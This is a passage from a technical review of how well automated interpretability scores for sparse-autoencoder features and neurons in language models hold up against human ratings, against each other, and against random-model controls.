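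The swaps on detection and fuzzing involve gaps of only one or two hundredths, so they could be chance. The change on responsiveness is harder to attribute to chance, because the older method went from 0.01 behind semantic regexes to 0.06 ahead, a shift of about four standard errors. The published standard deviations are larger than this shift, at around 0.2, because they measure how much individual features vary. An average over 520 features is much less uncertain.

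GPT-4o raised the older method's clarity by 0.14 and the newer method's by 0.02, but slightly lowered clarity for semantic regexes. The gap between the two Neuronpedia methods fell from 0.26 to 0.14, which fits the earlier finding that layout matters less for a stronger explainer. But GPT-4o also wrote the test texts, and it may have been better at turning the older method's short descriptions into text that activates the feature. Testing GPT-4o mini's explanations with texts written by GPT-4o, and the reverse, would separate the two effects.

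## Checks against human ratings and other measures of quality

Most of the effects described so far are differences in automated scores. A new prompt or a larger explainer can raise a score by making the explanation more accurate, but also by producing wording that happens to suit the scorer or the test passages. Comparing the scores with human judgments, and with each other, helps to show which gains come from more accurate explanations.

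### Human ratings of explanations

Paulo and colleagues had people rate 81 explanations of SAE features on 700 passages, with at least five passages per explanation. For each passage, the rater judged the explanation to be unrelated to the text (1), vaguely related to it (2), incomplete but present in the text (3), or a description of the tokens' activation (4). The researchers averaged each explanation's ratings and correlated the averages with five automated scores.

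The surprisal score measures how much an explanation helps a language model predict text. The scorer computes the probability of each passage twice, once after reading the explanation and once after reading the placeholder "Various unrelated sentences". A good explanation should raise the probability of passages that activate the feature more than that of passages that don't. The score is the AUROC for using this increase to tell the two groups apart.

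| Score | Spearman correlation with human ratings | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.69 | 0.55 to 0.80 |
| Simulation | 0.60 | 0.43 to 0.73 |
| Detection | 0.59 | 0.42 to 0.72 |
| Surprisal | 0.34 | 0.12 to 0.53 |
| Embedding | 0.32 | 0.10 to 0.51 |

Paulo and colleagues don't publish intervals, so the standard errors here are estimated from the sample size. The sample of 81 explanations is large enough to show that fuzzing, simulation and detection agree with people better than the embedding score does, but too small to rank those three. Detection leads embedding by more than three standard errors, while fuzzing leads simulation and detection by only about one and a half.

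A second limitation is that the raters judged explanations of different features, and more explanations of the same kind would not remove it. Some features are easier to describe than others, so a score can correlate well with human ratings just by separating easy features from hard ones. Choosing a prompt requires comparing two explanations of the same feature, often with a score difference of about 0.03. That is only a fifth of the standard deviation across features, and the human check does not show whether people would notice it.

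The ratings may also be too high for broad explanations. The fourth option makes sense only for passages that activate the feature, so the raters probably saw few inactive ones, if any. For the feature that responds to "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", the explanation "the word stop" could then get a high rating on every passage. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar criticism of earlier crowd studies. Raters who see only the most strongly activating inputs can judge whether the explanation fits those inputs, but not whether the neuron also activates on other inputs that fit the explanation.

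### Finding the odd passage out

In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) asked people to pick out the intruder among five short passages, four of which activate a feature and one of which does not. The task requires no explanation of the feature. Brackets mark the active tokens in the four passages and randomly chosen tokens in the intruder.

The two researchers did the task themselves for 105 features from SAEs trained on SmolLM2, a model with 135 million parameters. They found the intruder 64% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. On 40 features that both judged, their accuracies correlated at 0.87, although each feature had only three to five trials.

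Human accuracy correlated at 0.77 with the fuzzing score and 0.48 with the detection score. This gap is more than four standard errors, so it is much stronger evidence than the earlier ratings were that fuzzing tracks human judgment better than detection does. Some of fuzzing's advantage may come from the format, because fuzzing and the intruder task both use marked tokens and detection does not.

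The task involves no explanation, so a feature's result doesn't depend on the prompt or explainer. The result therefore can't show which setting produces better explanations, but it can help locate a failure. If people easily find the intruder but the explanation scores badly, the feature has a recognizable pattern that the explainer or scorer missed.

Comparison with human results also gives some support for using larger scorers. Paulo and Belrose gave the same task to several language models and compared the results with their own on 56 features. The correlation with the human results was 0.52 for Llama 3.1 8b, 0.76 for Llama 3.1 70b and 0.83 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Llama 8b found the intruder only 27% of the time, barely better than guessing. In the ordinary pipeline, the scorer reads an explanation, which is a different and possibly easier task, so the drop in performance with smaller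 models may be smaller there.

Human accuracy was higher, at 78%, when the four active passages came from the top of the activation range. It fell on weaker activations but stayed well above chance. Weak activations are therefore not just noise, which is a reason to include them among the explainer's examples. However, the food feature showed that an explainer may not make good use of them.

### How well the scores agree with each other

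Paulo and colleagues also computed all five scores for the same 800 explanations, from four layers of the 131,000-feature SAE on Gemma 2 9b. The table shows the Spearman correlations.

| | Detection | Simulation | Embedding | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| Detection | | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Simulation | | | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Embedding | | | | 0.79 |

The correlations mostly reflect what each test requires. Fuzzing and simulation scores both depend on which tokens activate the feature, and they correlate well. Embedding and surprisal scores depend on the whole passage, and they also correlate well with each other but poorly with simulation scores. Detection scores depend on the whole passage too, but they correlate about equally with fuzzing and embedding scores.

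A single feature's scores can differ far more than these averages suggest. For example, one feature's explanation, "URLs or hyperlinks containing query parameters", scores 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation. In fuzzing, the scorer sees either a marked link or some other marked text, so it can answer correctly by recognizing a link. In simulation, it has to predict which pieces of the link activate the feature, and the explanation is not specific enough for that.

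Another feature scores 0.90 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection, which is below chance. Its explanation describes verbs that link a subject to additional information. The scorer can use this to recognize the marked words in "This is needed because", but nearly any passage contains such a verb, so the scorer can't use it to identify which passages activate the feature. A researcher who saw only the fuzzing score would think the explanation was excellent.

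#### Why tuning on one score may not help another

The correlations show roughly how much of an advantage on one score carries over to another. If scores are roughly bell-shaped, the top 10% of explanations on one score average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean on that score, and should average 1.75r standard deviations above the mean on a second score with correlation r. The top 10% by simulation would therefore average 1.3 standard deviations above the mean on fuzzing, but only 0.5 on the embedding score.

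Even this correlation may overstate how well the scores agree on which prompt is better. Part of it comes from features that are easy to explain and do well on every test, and changing the prompt doesn't make a feature easier to explain. For example, an instruction to name exact tokens could raise the simulation and fuzzing scores without bringing the explanation closer in meaning to the active passages, so the embedding score might stay the same or fall.

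Of the sampling methods, top sampling came last on fuzzing but first on the embedding score. The human ratings can't fully settle which score to trust here, because the raters judged a separate set of explanations and weren't asked to compare explanations generated from top examples with those generated from random ones.

### Features selected by simulation score

Puri and colleagues tested directly whether descriptions with high simulation scores also score well on other measures. They compared the top 10% of Transluce's descriptions of Llama 3.1 8b neurons, ranked by simulation score, with the whole sample. The top group was only slightly better on clarity and responsiveness, and it was worse on purity. If simulation were as closely related to clarity as it is to fuzzing, the top group should have scored more than one standard deviation higher on clarity.

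Puri and colleagues also wrote their own descriptions of the same neurons. These had slightly lower clarity than Transluce's but much higher responsiveness and purity. They attribute the difference to Transluce's training on simulation scores, which they consider closer to clarity than to the other two measures.

This plausibly explains the difference between the two sets of descriptions. It doesn't fully explain why the top 10% had lower purity than the rest, because the same explainer wrote all of Transluce's descriptions. The choice of test passages may also have contributed. The usual simulation test includes few moderate activations, where a polysemantic neuron's other uses often appear. The purity test includes many passages from that range, which lower the score of a neuron with several uses.

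The experiment tested neurons, which tend to have more unrelated uses than SAE features, so purity might drop less for an SAE. GPT-4o mini also made all the judgments behind FADE's measures, so the result shows that the measures disagree, but not which one best matches a person's idea of a good explanation.

#### Features that are easier to describe by their effects

A low score can also mean that the explanation describes the text that activates a feature when the feature's effect on the model's output would be easier to describe. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9b that makes the model write words about reputation, but the passages that activate it have no simple description. Its detection score is 0.6.

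The intervention score measures how well an explanation describes a feature's effect on the model's output. It is the average increase in the log-probability that a scorer assigns to the explanation after reading text the model wrote with the feature strengthened, compared with text it wrote without the change. For this test, the explainer saw which next tokens the feature made more likely, instead of the passages that activate it.

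Across features, intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores. Some features with poor fuzzing scores may therefore have simple effects, and a better prompt or more activating passages would do little to improve their explanations.

### Features that miss similar text

An explanation can also score well even though the feature often fails to activate on text that matches it. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) looked for such features in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. For each feature, they gave GPT-4.1 mini 15 short excerpts that activate it and had the model write ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it.

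The prompt contained examples but no explanation of the feature. In preliminary experiments, adding an automated explanation made the new texts less likely to activate the feature. Tian and colleagues think this happened because the explanations were sometimes too general. The result is a reason for caution about the quality of typical explanations.

The main test covered 2,061 features of a Gemma Scope SAE with 1 million features. Of these, 1,347 had an automated explanation score of at least 0.9. Most of the high-scoring features were also sensitive, but 82 (6%) responded to at most half of the new texts, and 23 responded to at most a fifth. Eight features with scores above 0.9 responded to none. For three of those eight, the cause may have been the new texts, which began with the words that should have activated the feature.

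To check whether the texts resembled the examples, people rated 102 texts without knowing where each came from. The raters included at least one of the researchers.

| Text | Number rated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New text that failed to activate the feature | 62 | 79% indistinguishable from the examples |
| Real text that activates the feature | 24 | 83% indistinguishable from the examples |
| New text written for a different feature | 16 | All unrelated or only weakly related |

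The difference between 79% and 83% could easily be due to chance, though with so few texts the true gap could be as large as 20 points. The check supports the conclusion that these features miss text that people consider equivalent. It covered only features with explanation scores of at least 0.9, where low sensitivity is most surprising.

High scores can occur with low sensitivity because random inactive passages seldom fit the explanation. Low sensitivity also limits how much a better explainer can raise clarity. If a feature is always inactive on ordinary text, and a tie between two inactive texts counts as half, clarity equals the share of written texts that activate the feature. A feature with a sensitivity of 0.2 would therefore have a clarity of about 0.2 even with a perfect explanation.

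Features can also look interpretable but get low explanation scores. Tian and colleagues saw this tendency among eight randomly chosen features with sensitivity of at least 0.8 but explanation scores of at most 0.6. They attribute the low scores mainly to noise in the automated evaluation. No independent raters checked their judgment that the features were interpretable, and eight features are too few to estimate how common the problem is. But a better prompt, sample or explainer could help most in these cases.

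Overall, sensitivity and the explanation score correlated at only 0.24. Sensitivity was also lower in wider SAEs, averaging 0.92–0.94 in those with 65,000 features and 0.85–0.87 in those with 1 million. Tian and colleagues excluded rare features and those that often stopped responding when the text was shortened. This removed 51% of the features they sampled from the smaller SAEs and 79% from the largest. The decline persisted when they changed the cutoff for shortened text.

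### Crowd ratings beyond the strongest activations

Human ratings would be more useful if they covered the whole activation range and included inputs that leave the feature inactive, but collecting them would be expensive. *Beyond Top Activations*, the published version of the work by Oikarinen and colleagues, scores an explanation by the correlation between a neuron's activation and the presence of the described concept across 50,000 images. Having people label every image would cost about $600 per explanation.

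Most concepts are rare, so a small random sample may contain no examples. The researchers used SigLIP, a model that matches images with text, to predict which images contain the concept. They sampled an image more often when this prediction and the neuron's activation suggested that it would contribute a lot to the correlation. They then gave the oversampled images less weight to avoid biasing the estimate. Random sampling needed about 13 times as many inputs to reach the same accuracy.

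The other problem was that paid crowd workers gave the wrong answer about 23% of the time. If a concept appears in 1% of images, a rater with that error rate would correctly mark 0.8% of a random sample and wrongly mark 23%, so only about one mark in 30 would be right. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore combined several ratings of each image with a prior estimate of how likely the concept was. This needed about a third as many ratings, and the two methods together cut the cost by a factor of about 40.

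The published study used 180 images per neuron, twice as many as the first version, and three raters instead of two. It cost $2,160 for 1,000 explanations. Even the best method's explanations had an average correlation of only about 0.2 with the neurons' activations, though rater errors probably lowered this figure.

SigLIP alone ranked the explanation methods in much the same order as the crowd did. That is encouraging for automated scores, but the two rankings were not fully independent, because in the main results the researchers combined the human ratings with prior estimates from SigLIP. The winning method also used SigLIP to produce its explanations. It still came first when the researchers used the same prior for every image, but by a smaller margin.

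The study covers neurons in two image classifiers, and its results may not carry over to SAE features in language models. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that explainers based on language models might do better on SAE features, which are easier to describe from the strongest activations alone. The sampling method should transfer more easily, because an embedding model that needs little compute could be used to estimate which passages fit an explanation. But raters would probably take longer to read passages than to look at images.

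### Which effects have human support

| Effect on automated scores | Human evidence |
|---|---|
| A more readable layout helps a weak explainer | Direct, but for neurons: raters preferred the new layouts of Lee and colleagues with GPT-3.5 |
| Few-shot demonstrations raise clarity | None |
| Activation values, reasoning steps and passage length matter little | None |
| Random and quantile sampling beat top sampling on fuzzing | Indirect, from image models |
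| Scores rise with more examples, up to about 40 | None |
| Stronger explainers write better explanations | Partial: people predicted activations better from the explanations by Claude and GPT-5, but the prompts may have differed |
| Very small scorers are less reliable | Indirect, from the intruder task |

The human-written explanations in the test by Paulo and colleagues don't belong in the right-hand column because automated scorers judged them. They scored about as well as Llama 70b's explanations, which shows only that the scorers could use both about equally well.

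Testing a setting directly with human raters would take fairly little work. Raters would compare two explanations of the same feature without knowing which setting produced each. They would also see passages that activate the feature, drawn from its whole activation range, and similar passages that don't activate it. With one judgment for each of about 200 features, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting a 60 to 40 preference. Example sampling is the most useful setting to test first, because the automated scores for it conflict.

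## Comparisons between sparse autoencoders, with neurons and with random controls

Researchers also average explanation scores over many features to compare one SAE with another or with a model's neurons. Paulo and colleagues used the same scale for this as for their tests of the pipeline, so we can compare the two sets of differences.

| What changes | Difference in median fuzzing score |
|---|---|
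| Prompt content (activation values or chain of thought) | Up to 0.01 |
| Number of examples (10 or 40) | 0.03 |
| Sampling (top or quantile) | 0.04 |
| Size of the explainer or scorer (Llama 8b or 70b) | 0.06 |
| SAE width (16,000 or 131,000 features) | 0.03 |
| Widest SAE or neurons, Gemma 2 9b | 0.14 to 0.17 |
| Widest SAE or neurons, Llama 3.1 8b | 0.26 to 0.27 |

The widest SAEs outscore neurons by more than the effect of any single pipeline choice in the table. The larger Gemma SAE outscores the smaller one by only as much as the effect of showing 40 examples instead of 10.

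Whether a pipeline choice can overturn a result also depends on how evenly it affects the two sides. Suppose SAE A leads SAE B by g, and a new pipeline raises A's score by a and B's by b. A's lead becomes g + a − b. If both SAEs get the new pipeline and their scores change by the same amount, the lead stays at g, however large the change. If only one SAE gets the new pipeline, the lead changes by the full shift in that SAE's score.

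The Gemma SAE with 131,000 features scores 0.76 with the standard pipeline, and the one with 16,000 scores 0.73. If only the larger SAE were scored with explanations from top examples, it would score 0.73 and tie with the smaller one. If only the larger SAE used Llama 8b in place of Llama 70b, it would score 0.70 and fall behind.

Several unfavorable choices could also add up. Paulo and colleagues changed one setting at a time, so their results don't show how the effects combine. If the four pipeline effects in the table simply added, they would total 0.14, enough to cancel the widest SAEs' smallest lead over neurons. But this would require one side to get the worse option every time and the other side the better one. They also measured these effects only on the SAE with 131,000 features, and neurons and smaller SAEs may respond differently.

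### SAE features and neurons

Paulo and colleagues counted a neuron as active on a token only if it was among the 32 or 256 most active neurons on that token. The cutoff of 32 roughly matches the number of active features per token in their SAEs for Gemma 2 9b.

| What the explanations describe | Fuzzing median (middle half) | Detection median |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9b, SAE with 131,000 features | 0.76 (0.67–0.86) | 0.74 |
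| Gemma 2 9b, SAE with 16,000 features | 0.73 (0.63–0.83) | 0.70 |
| Gemma 2 9b, top 32 neurons | 0.62 (0.54–0.70) | 0.59 |
| Gemma 2 9b, top 256 neurons | 0.59 (0.53–0.65) | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8b, SAE with 262,000 features | 0.81 (0.71–0.86) | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8b, top 32 neurons | 0.55 (0.51–0.62) | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 8b, top 256 neurons | 0.54 (0.49–0.60) | 0.53 |

On Llama, the scores of the SAE features and the top 32 neurons barely overlap. Three quarters of the SAE features score at least 0.71, while three quarters of the neurons score at most 0.62. The typical neuron explanation is hardly better than a random explanation, which scores 0.51. On Gemma, the scores overlap more. The smaller SAE scores only 0.11 higher than the top 32 neurons, though this gap is still almost twice the largest pipeline effect.

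The stricter cutoff raised the scores of Gemma's neurons by 0.03, so an even stricter one might raise them further. However, for neurons to outscore SAE features on fuzzing, a change would have to raise their scores by at least 0.11 more than it raised the features' scores. None of the settings Paulo and colleagues tested had a total effect that large.

The range of test passages could matter more. Bricken and colleagues suspected that polysemantic neurons show their other meanings mainly at lower activations. If so, this test, which covers the whole activation range, lowers their scores more than those of SAE features. Testing only the strongest activations would probably narrow the gap, but might not close it.

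#### A measure on which neurons lead

Puri and colleagues compared SAE features with neurons at layer 20 of Gemma 2 2b. The SAE features scored higher on responsiveness and purity but lower on clarity. The next table shows the SAE features' lead under four versions of the pipeline, with negative numbers where neurons scored higher.

| Pipeline | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
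| Brackets, 15 sentences | −0.10 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Numbers instead of brackets | −0.08 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Brackets, 5 sentences | −0.07 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Brackets, 50 sentences | −0.09 | 0.02 | 0.09 |

The order is the same in every row. Going from 5 to 50 sentences raised clarity by similar amounts for both, changing the gap between them by only 0.02.

Puri and colleagues attribute the clarity result to a cluster of SAE features with imprecise descriptions, such as "belt" for a feature that responds to "under someone's belt". These features have low clarity but moderate to high responsiveness and purity. On this account, SAE features are harder to describe exactly because they respond to narrower concepts than neurons do.

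The clarity measure may also favor neurons. It gives full credit whenever a text written from an explanation activates the unit more than an ordinary text does, however small the difference. A neuron takes graded values, so text on roughly the right topic can raise its activation slightly and earn that credit. An SAE feature usually stays at exactly zero until the text is close enough to what it responds to. Clarity also ignores the sign of the difference, so a neuron would still score high if the written texts consistently gave it lower values than ordinary text did. An SAE feature has less opportunity to benefit from this because its activations cannot go below zero.

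Layer choice could matter more than any of these pipeline settings. Puri and colleagues scored neurons at four layers but SAE features at only one.

| Layer of Gemma 2 2b | Neuron clarity | Neuron responsiveness | Neuron purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| 12 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| 20 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| 25 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.54 |

The comparison used layer 20, which is the neurons' best layer on all three measures and also the layer used to tune the prompts. At layer 12, neurons scored 0.23 lower on clarity than at layer 20. If SAE features lost less than 0.13 there, they would overtake neurons on clarity too. The finding that neurons are clearer is therefore well supported for one layer of one model, but it could easily fail at another.

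Using explanations from different sources would change the result more directly. Neuronpedia's published explanations for the same SAE score 0.43 on clarity, 0.67 on responsiveness and 0.60 on purity. Puri and colleagues' explanations of neurons score higher on all three measures, though by only 0.01 on purity. When the same pipeline produces both sets of explanations, this SAE leads on responsiveness and purity.

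SAE features score much higher than neurons on faithfulness, at 0.16 to 0.18 compared with 0.01. But Puri and colleagues multiplied a neuron's current activation by factors of up to 50, whereas for an SAE feature they multiplied the highest activation found anywhere in the corpus. A neuron that was close to zero on a token would therefore stay fairly close to zero, while an SAE feature would get a very large value. The gap may reflect the strength of the intervention rather than the quality of the explanations.

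### Wider and narrower SAEs

On Gemma 2 9b, Paulo and colleagues found that the SAE with 131,000 features scored higher than the one with 16,000, by 0.03 on fuzzing and 0.04 on detection. If they scored about 500 features from each SAE, both differences are around three standard errors. On Gemma 2 2b, Puri and colleagues found that an SAE with 16,000 features scored higher than one with 65,000. They used both their own explanations and Neuronpedia's.

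| Explanations | SAE width | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puri and colleagues | 16,000 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| Puri and colleagues | 65,000 | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| Neuronpedia | 16,000 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| Neuronpedia | 65,000 | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.13 |

The smaller SAE leads on all four measures with either set of explanations. Its lead on clarity is 0.11 with one set and 0.14 with the other, at least five standard errors in both cases. Its leads on purity are smaller, at 0.03 and 0.04, and less certain.

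The table also shows that mixing pipelines can reverse a comparison. The larger SAE with Puri and colleagues' explanations scores higher than the smaller SAE with Neuronpedia's on clarity (0.46 to 0.43), responsiveness (0.71 to 0.67) and purity (0.66 to 0.60). Someone who used published explanations for the smaller SAE and wrote new ones for the larger SAE would conclude that the larger one is easier to explain. Puri and colleagues' pipeline raised clarity by 0.14 for one SAE and 0.17 for the other, which is more than the difference between the SAEs.

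Each research group used the same pipeline for both of its SAEs, so mixed pipelines can't explain why the two groups disagree. But the groups differed from each other in many ways.

| | Paulo and colleagues | Puri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Subject model | Gemma 2 9b | Gemma 2 2b |
| SAE widths | 16,000 and 131,000 | 16,000 and 65,000 |
| Average active features per token | About 39 and 43 | 71 and 114 |
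| Text searched for active passages | 10 million tokens | 2.3 billion tokens |
| Examples shown to the explainer | 40 from the whole activation range | Usually 15 from the top 1,000 sentences |
| Scorer | Llama 3.1 70b | GPT-4o mini |
| Main measures | Fuzzing and detection | Clarity, responsiveness and purity |

#### Narrow features and broad explanations

The difference in measures could explain most or all of the disagreement. Puri and colleagues suspect that a wider SAE divides concepts more finely, so the explainer has more trouble naming the exact concept. Failing to name it barely lowers the detection score when the inactive passages are chosen at random.

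Suppose the smaller SAE has a feature for the names of months, and the larger one has a feature that activates on months only in the dates of legal documents. The explainer describes both as "names of months". In a detection test, every passage that activates the narrow feature contains a month and few random passages do, so the explanation scores almost perfectly. But texts written from the explanation would mostly mention birthdays and holidays, which would not activate the narrow feature, so the explanation would score low on clarity.

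The narrow feature could even get a higher detection score than the broad one, because its active passages are more alike. A single change in the features could therefore make the wider SAE look better to one group and worse to the other. In Puri and colleagues' results, clarity fell most and purity fell only slightly, which fits this account.

Tian and colleagues found lower sensitivity in wider SAEs, which would also reduce clarity. But sensitivity fell less in their results than clarity did in Puri and colleagues', even though Tian and colleagues covered a much greater range of widths, so lower sensitivity probably explains only part of the drop in clarity.

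#### Sparsity

Puri and colleagues' larger SAE had 60% more active features per token than their smaller one. In the SAEs that Paulo and colleagues used, the number of active features per token differed by only about 10% between the two widths, on average across layers. Puri and colleagues' comparison therefore changed both width and sparsity, while Paulo and colleagues' came closer to changing width alone. If SAEs with more active features per token are harder to explain, sparsity could account for some of the disadvantage of Puri and colleagues' wider SAE. They did not compare SAEs of the same width but different sparsity, which would have separated the two effects.

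#### Rare features

The amount of text matters because wider SAEs have more rare features, which may not be active in enough passages for both the explainer and the test. A feature that is active on one token in a million would be active on only about ten tokens in Paulo and colleagues' sample and on more than 2,000 in the text that Puri and colleagues searched.

A rough calculation shows how much the missing features could lower the medians. Suppose the published medians leave out all features active fewer than 200 times, about 30% of the larger SAE and 10% of the smaller one, and that all of these would have scored below the published median. The median for the whole larger SAE would then be the score now at the 29th percentile, because (0.5 − 0.3)/0.7 = 0.29, and the median for the smaller SAE would be the score now at the 44th, because (0.5 − 0.1)/0.9 = 0.44. Judging by the published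 quartiles, these scores are about 0.68 and 0.71.

The smaller SAE would then lead by 0.03. This is the worst case for the wider SAE, and if rare features are as easy to explain as the rest, the published order stands. The result therefore depends on features the test may have excluded. A researcher could check this by searching much more text for passages that activate a few hundred of the rare features, then scoring those features in the same way.

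#### What the choice of examples could add

Paulo and colleagues drew examples from the whole activation range. If this harms explanations more in small SAEs, as EleutherAI's researchers suspected, it would have increased the wider SAE's lead. Sampling changes the wider SAE's fuzzing score by 0.04, so if the effect on the smaller SAE differs by even part of that amount, it would matter for a lead of 0.03.

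The choice of measure seems the most likely of these possible causes to have had a large effect, since the clarity gap is much wider than the others. Sparsity and rare features are also plausible causes, so neither result supports a general rule about width. Applying both measures to one pair of SAEs with equal sparsity would show how much of the disagreement comes from the measure.

The same caution applies to comparing SAEs at different places in a model. Paulo and colleagues report higher scores for SAEs on the residual stream than for SAEs on the output of an MLP, the part of a layer that contains the neurons. For Llama 3.1 8b, the fuzzing scores are 0.81 and 0.79, and the detection scores are 0.83 and 0.79. The fuzzing gap is about two standard errors and smaller than the effect of sampling. Comparing Llama's SAE with Gemma's is even riskier, because the passages came from the collection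 used to train the Llama SAEs, whereas the Gemma SAEs were trained on different text. Passages closer to the training text had raised Gemma's detection score by 0.02.

### SAEs trained on random models

A high score is often taken as evidence that an SAE found something the subject model had learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this by training SAEs on models that had learned nothing. They used the Pythia family, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared the trained models with three random versions:

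- the model as it was before any training
- the trained model with all its weights replaced by random numbers that keep each weight matrix's mean and variance
- the same replacement, but with the trained token embeddings kept (the vectors that represent each token at the model's input)

As a further control, they gave the trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared, so even two occurrences of the same word had unrelated vectors. They expected explanations to score at chance here.

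Heap and colleagues drew 100 features from each SAE and had Llama 3.1 70b write and score all the explanations, using passages with the highest activations. They measured fuzzing by AUROC, where chance is 0.5. In Pythia 6.9b, the curves for the trained and random models overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. Detection results were similar.

The averages appear only in plots, but the scores of individual features indicate their approximate size. Sixteen randomly chosen features from the trained 6.9b model, two from each layer tested, scored between 0.63 and 0.99 and averaged 0.85. Five features from the control scored between 0.46 and 0.57.

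The experiment rules out a large advantage for the trained model more convincingly than a small one. The sixteen trained features have a standard deviation of about 0.11, so with 100 features per SAE, the standard error of a difference between two averages is about 0.016. At any one layer, a gap of 0.03 would therefore be hard to distinguish from chance, and the gap between widths in Paulo and colleagues' results is no larger than that.

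Trained and random models do not always score alike. In smaller models such as Pythia 70m, the random versions scored relatively low, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. Heap and colleagues note that Bricken and colleagues had also found a clear difference between trained and random single-layer models. The claim is therefore only that high scores are not sufficient evidence of learning.

#### Why random models score well

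A model with random weights still receives real text, which is already sparse because any given word is absent from most passages. Suppose an input vector is x = Dz, where z is a list of mostly zero values, each standing for something in the input, and D turns that list into a vector. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions but not the sparse list z, which an SAE can still recover. Real models also contain nonlinear steps, and in small simulations by Heap and colleagues, random networks seemed to make their inputs even sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open whether preserving the sparsity of the input or increasing it matters more.

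The features that Heap and colleagues found in random models tend to respond to one word or a few. Examples are features active on "trainers", "papers" and "small". To measure this, they computed the share pₜ of a feature's total activation that falls on each token t in its top passages, and then the entropy of these shares, −Σ pₜ log pₜ. The entropy is zero when all the activation falls on one token and rises as the activation spreads over more tokens. It increased from layer to layer in the trained models but not in the random ones.

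In random models, features with high entropy usually had low fuzzing scores. The trained model had some features with both high entropy and high scores, including one at layer 20 that was active on parts of many different surnames and scored 0.90. An average over all features hides this difference, because a feature for the word "small" counts as much as one for surnames.

#### Whether a better pipeline would help

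Heap and colleagues did not vary the explainer, the prompt or the sampling, though they mention other explainers as future work. But some of their examples suggest that a better pipeline could raise the random models' scores too. In one random model, a feature was active on "Stark" in all three of its strongest passages, in the names Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark. The explainer described the feature as nouns for individuals or entities with possession or authority. It described another feature, active on "lat" in its strongest passages, as common nouns, proper nouns or adjectives in various contexts.

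These are poor explanations of what seem to be very simple features. The prompt may be partly responsible. Heap and colleagues built on the pipeline of Paulo and colleagues, whose prompt includes an instruction not to focus on giving examples of important tokens. A prompt that encouraged exact words would probably lead to better explanations of single-word features, which are common in random models.

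Harder inactive passages might not separate trained models from random ones either. If a feature is active on every "small", the explanation "the word small" remains correct even when the inactive passages come from similar features. A trained model's feature that depends on context is easier to describe too broadly, so its score could drop more on the harder test. This conclusion therefore still requires running a random model through the same pipeline and comparing features of similar entropy, even if the pipeline is made better or stricter.

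A poor SAE can also get explanation scores similar to those of a better one. On Pythia 1b, Heap and colleagues trained an SAE with only twice as many features as the model's internal vector has entries and four features active per token, while their usual SAEs had 64 times as many features as entries and 32 active per token. The small SAE reconstructed the model's activity clearly worse, but its explanation scores were similar. Scores did fall sharply in later layers when the researchers trained an SAE on 1 million tokens instead of 1 billion, so the scores can reveal some failures.

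#### A random SAE is a different control

Paulo and colleagues report scores of 0.55 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection for a "randomly initialized" SAE. Heap and colleagues randomized something different, so the two groups' results need not conflict.

| Control | Subject model | SAE | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random SAE (Paulo and colleagues) | Trained | Random | Fuzzing accuracy 0.55, compared with 0.76 for a trained SAE |
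| Random model (Heap and colleagues) | Random | Trained | Similar to a trained model in many settings |
| Random input vectors (Heap and colleagues) | Trained | Trained | Near chance |

Paulo and colleagues describe a random SAE with 131,072 random directions, of which the 50 most active on each token count as active. Its low score shows that training the SAE matters. The gap of 0.21 is much larger than any of their pipeline effects, so this conclusion is fairly safe. But the comparison can't show whether the subject model's training matters, because the subject model was trained in both cases. An SAE can pass this first control easily and still capture patterns already present in the text.

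### Swapping the explainer and the scorer

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* compares two ways to train SAEs, with the scoring repeated using different models. The paper concerns unusually large values in a few entries of a model's internal vectors. In some models, these values cause more than 90% of the variation in the vectors to lie along a single direction. SAEs then use dozens of features to reconstruct that direction, and the set of features differs between training runs.

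The proposed correction, called bypass, removes this direction before training the SAE and adds it back to the SAE's output. To see whether this made features easier to explain, the researchers took the 100 most important features and 100 random features from each of two SAEs, one standard and one with bypass, for each of eight models. They measured a feature's importance by how much the subject model's predictions worsened when they set that feature to zero.

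Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral-Small-24B each wrote explanations and scored the other's. The table shows how much higher the important features scored with bypass, measured by AUROC. The harder inactive passages come from similar features.

| Subject model | Random inactive, Qwen explains | Random inactive, Mistral explains | Harder inactive, Qwen explains | Harder inactive, Mistral explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
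| GPT-2 | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.22 | −0.01 |
| Pythia 160m | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Pythia 1.4b | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Pythia 6.9b | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Qwen 2.5 7b | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8b | −0.09 | −0.10 | −0.18 | −0.20 |
| Gemma 2 2b | −0.04 | −0.04 | −0.06 | −0.06 |
| Gemma 2 9b | 0.01 | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.00 |

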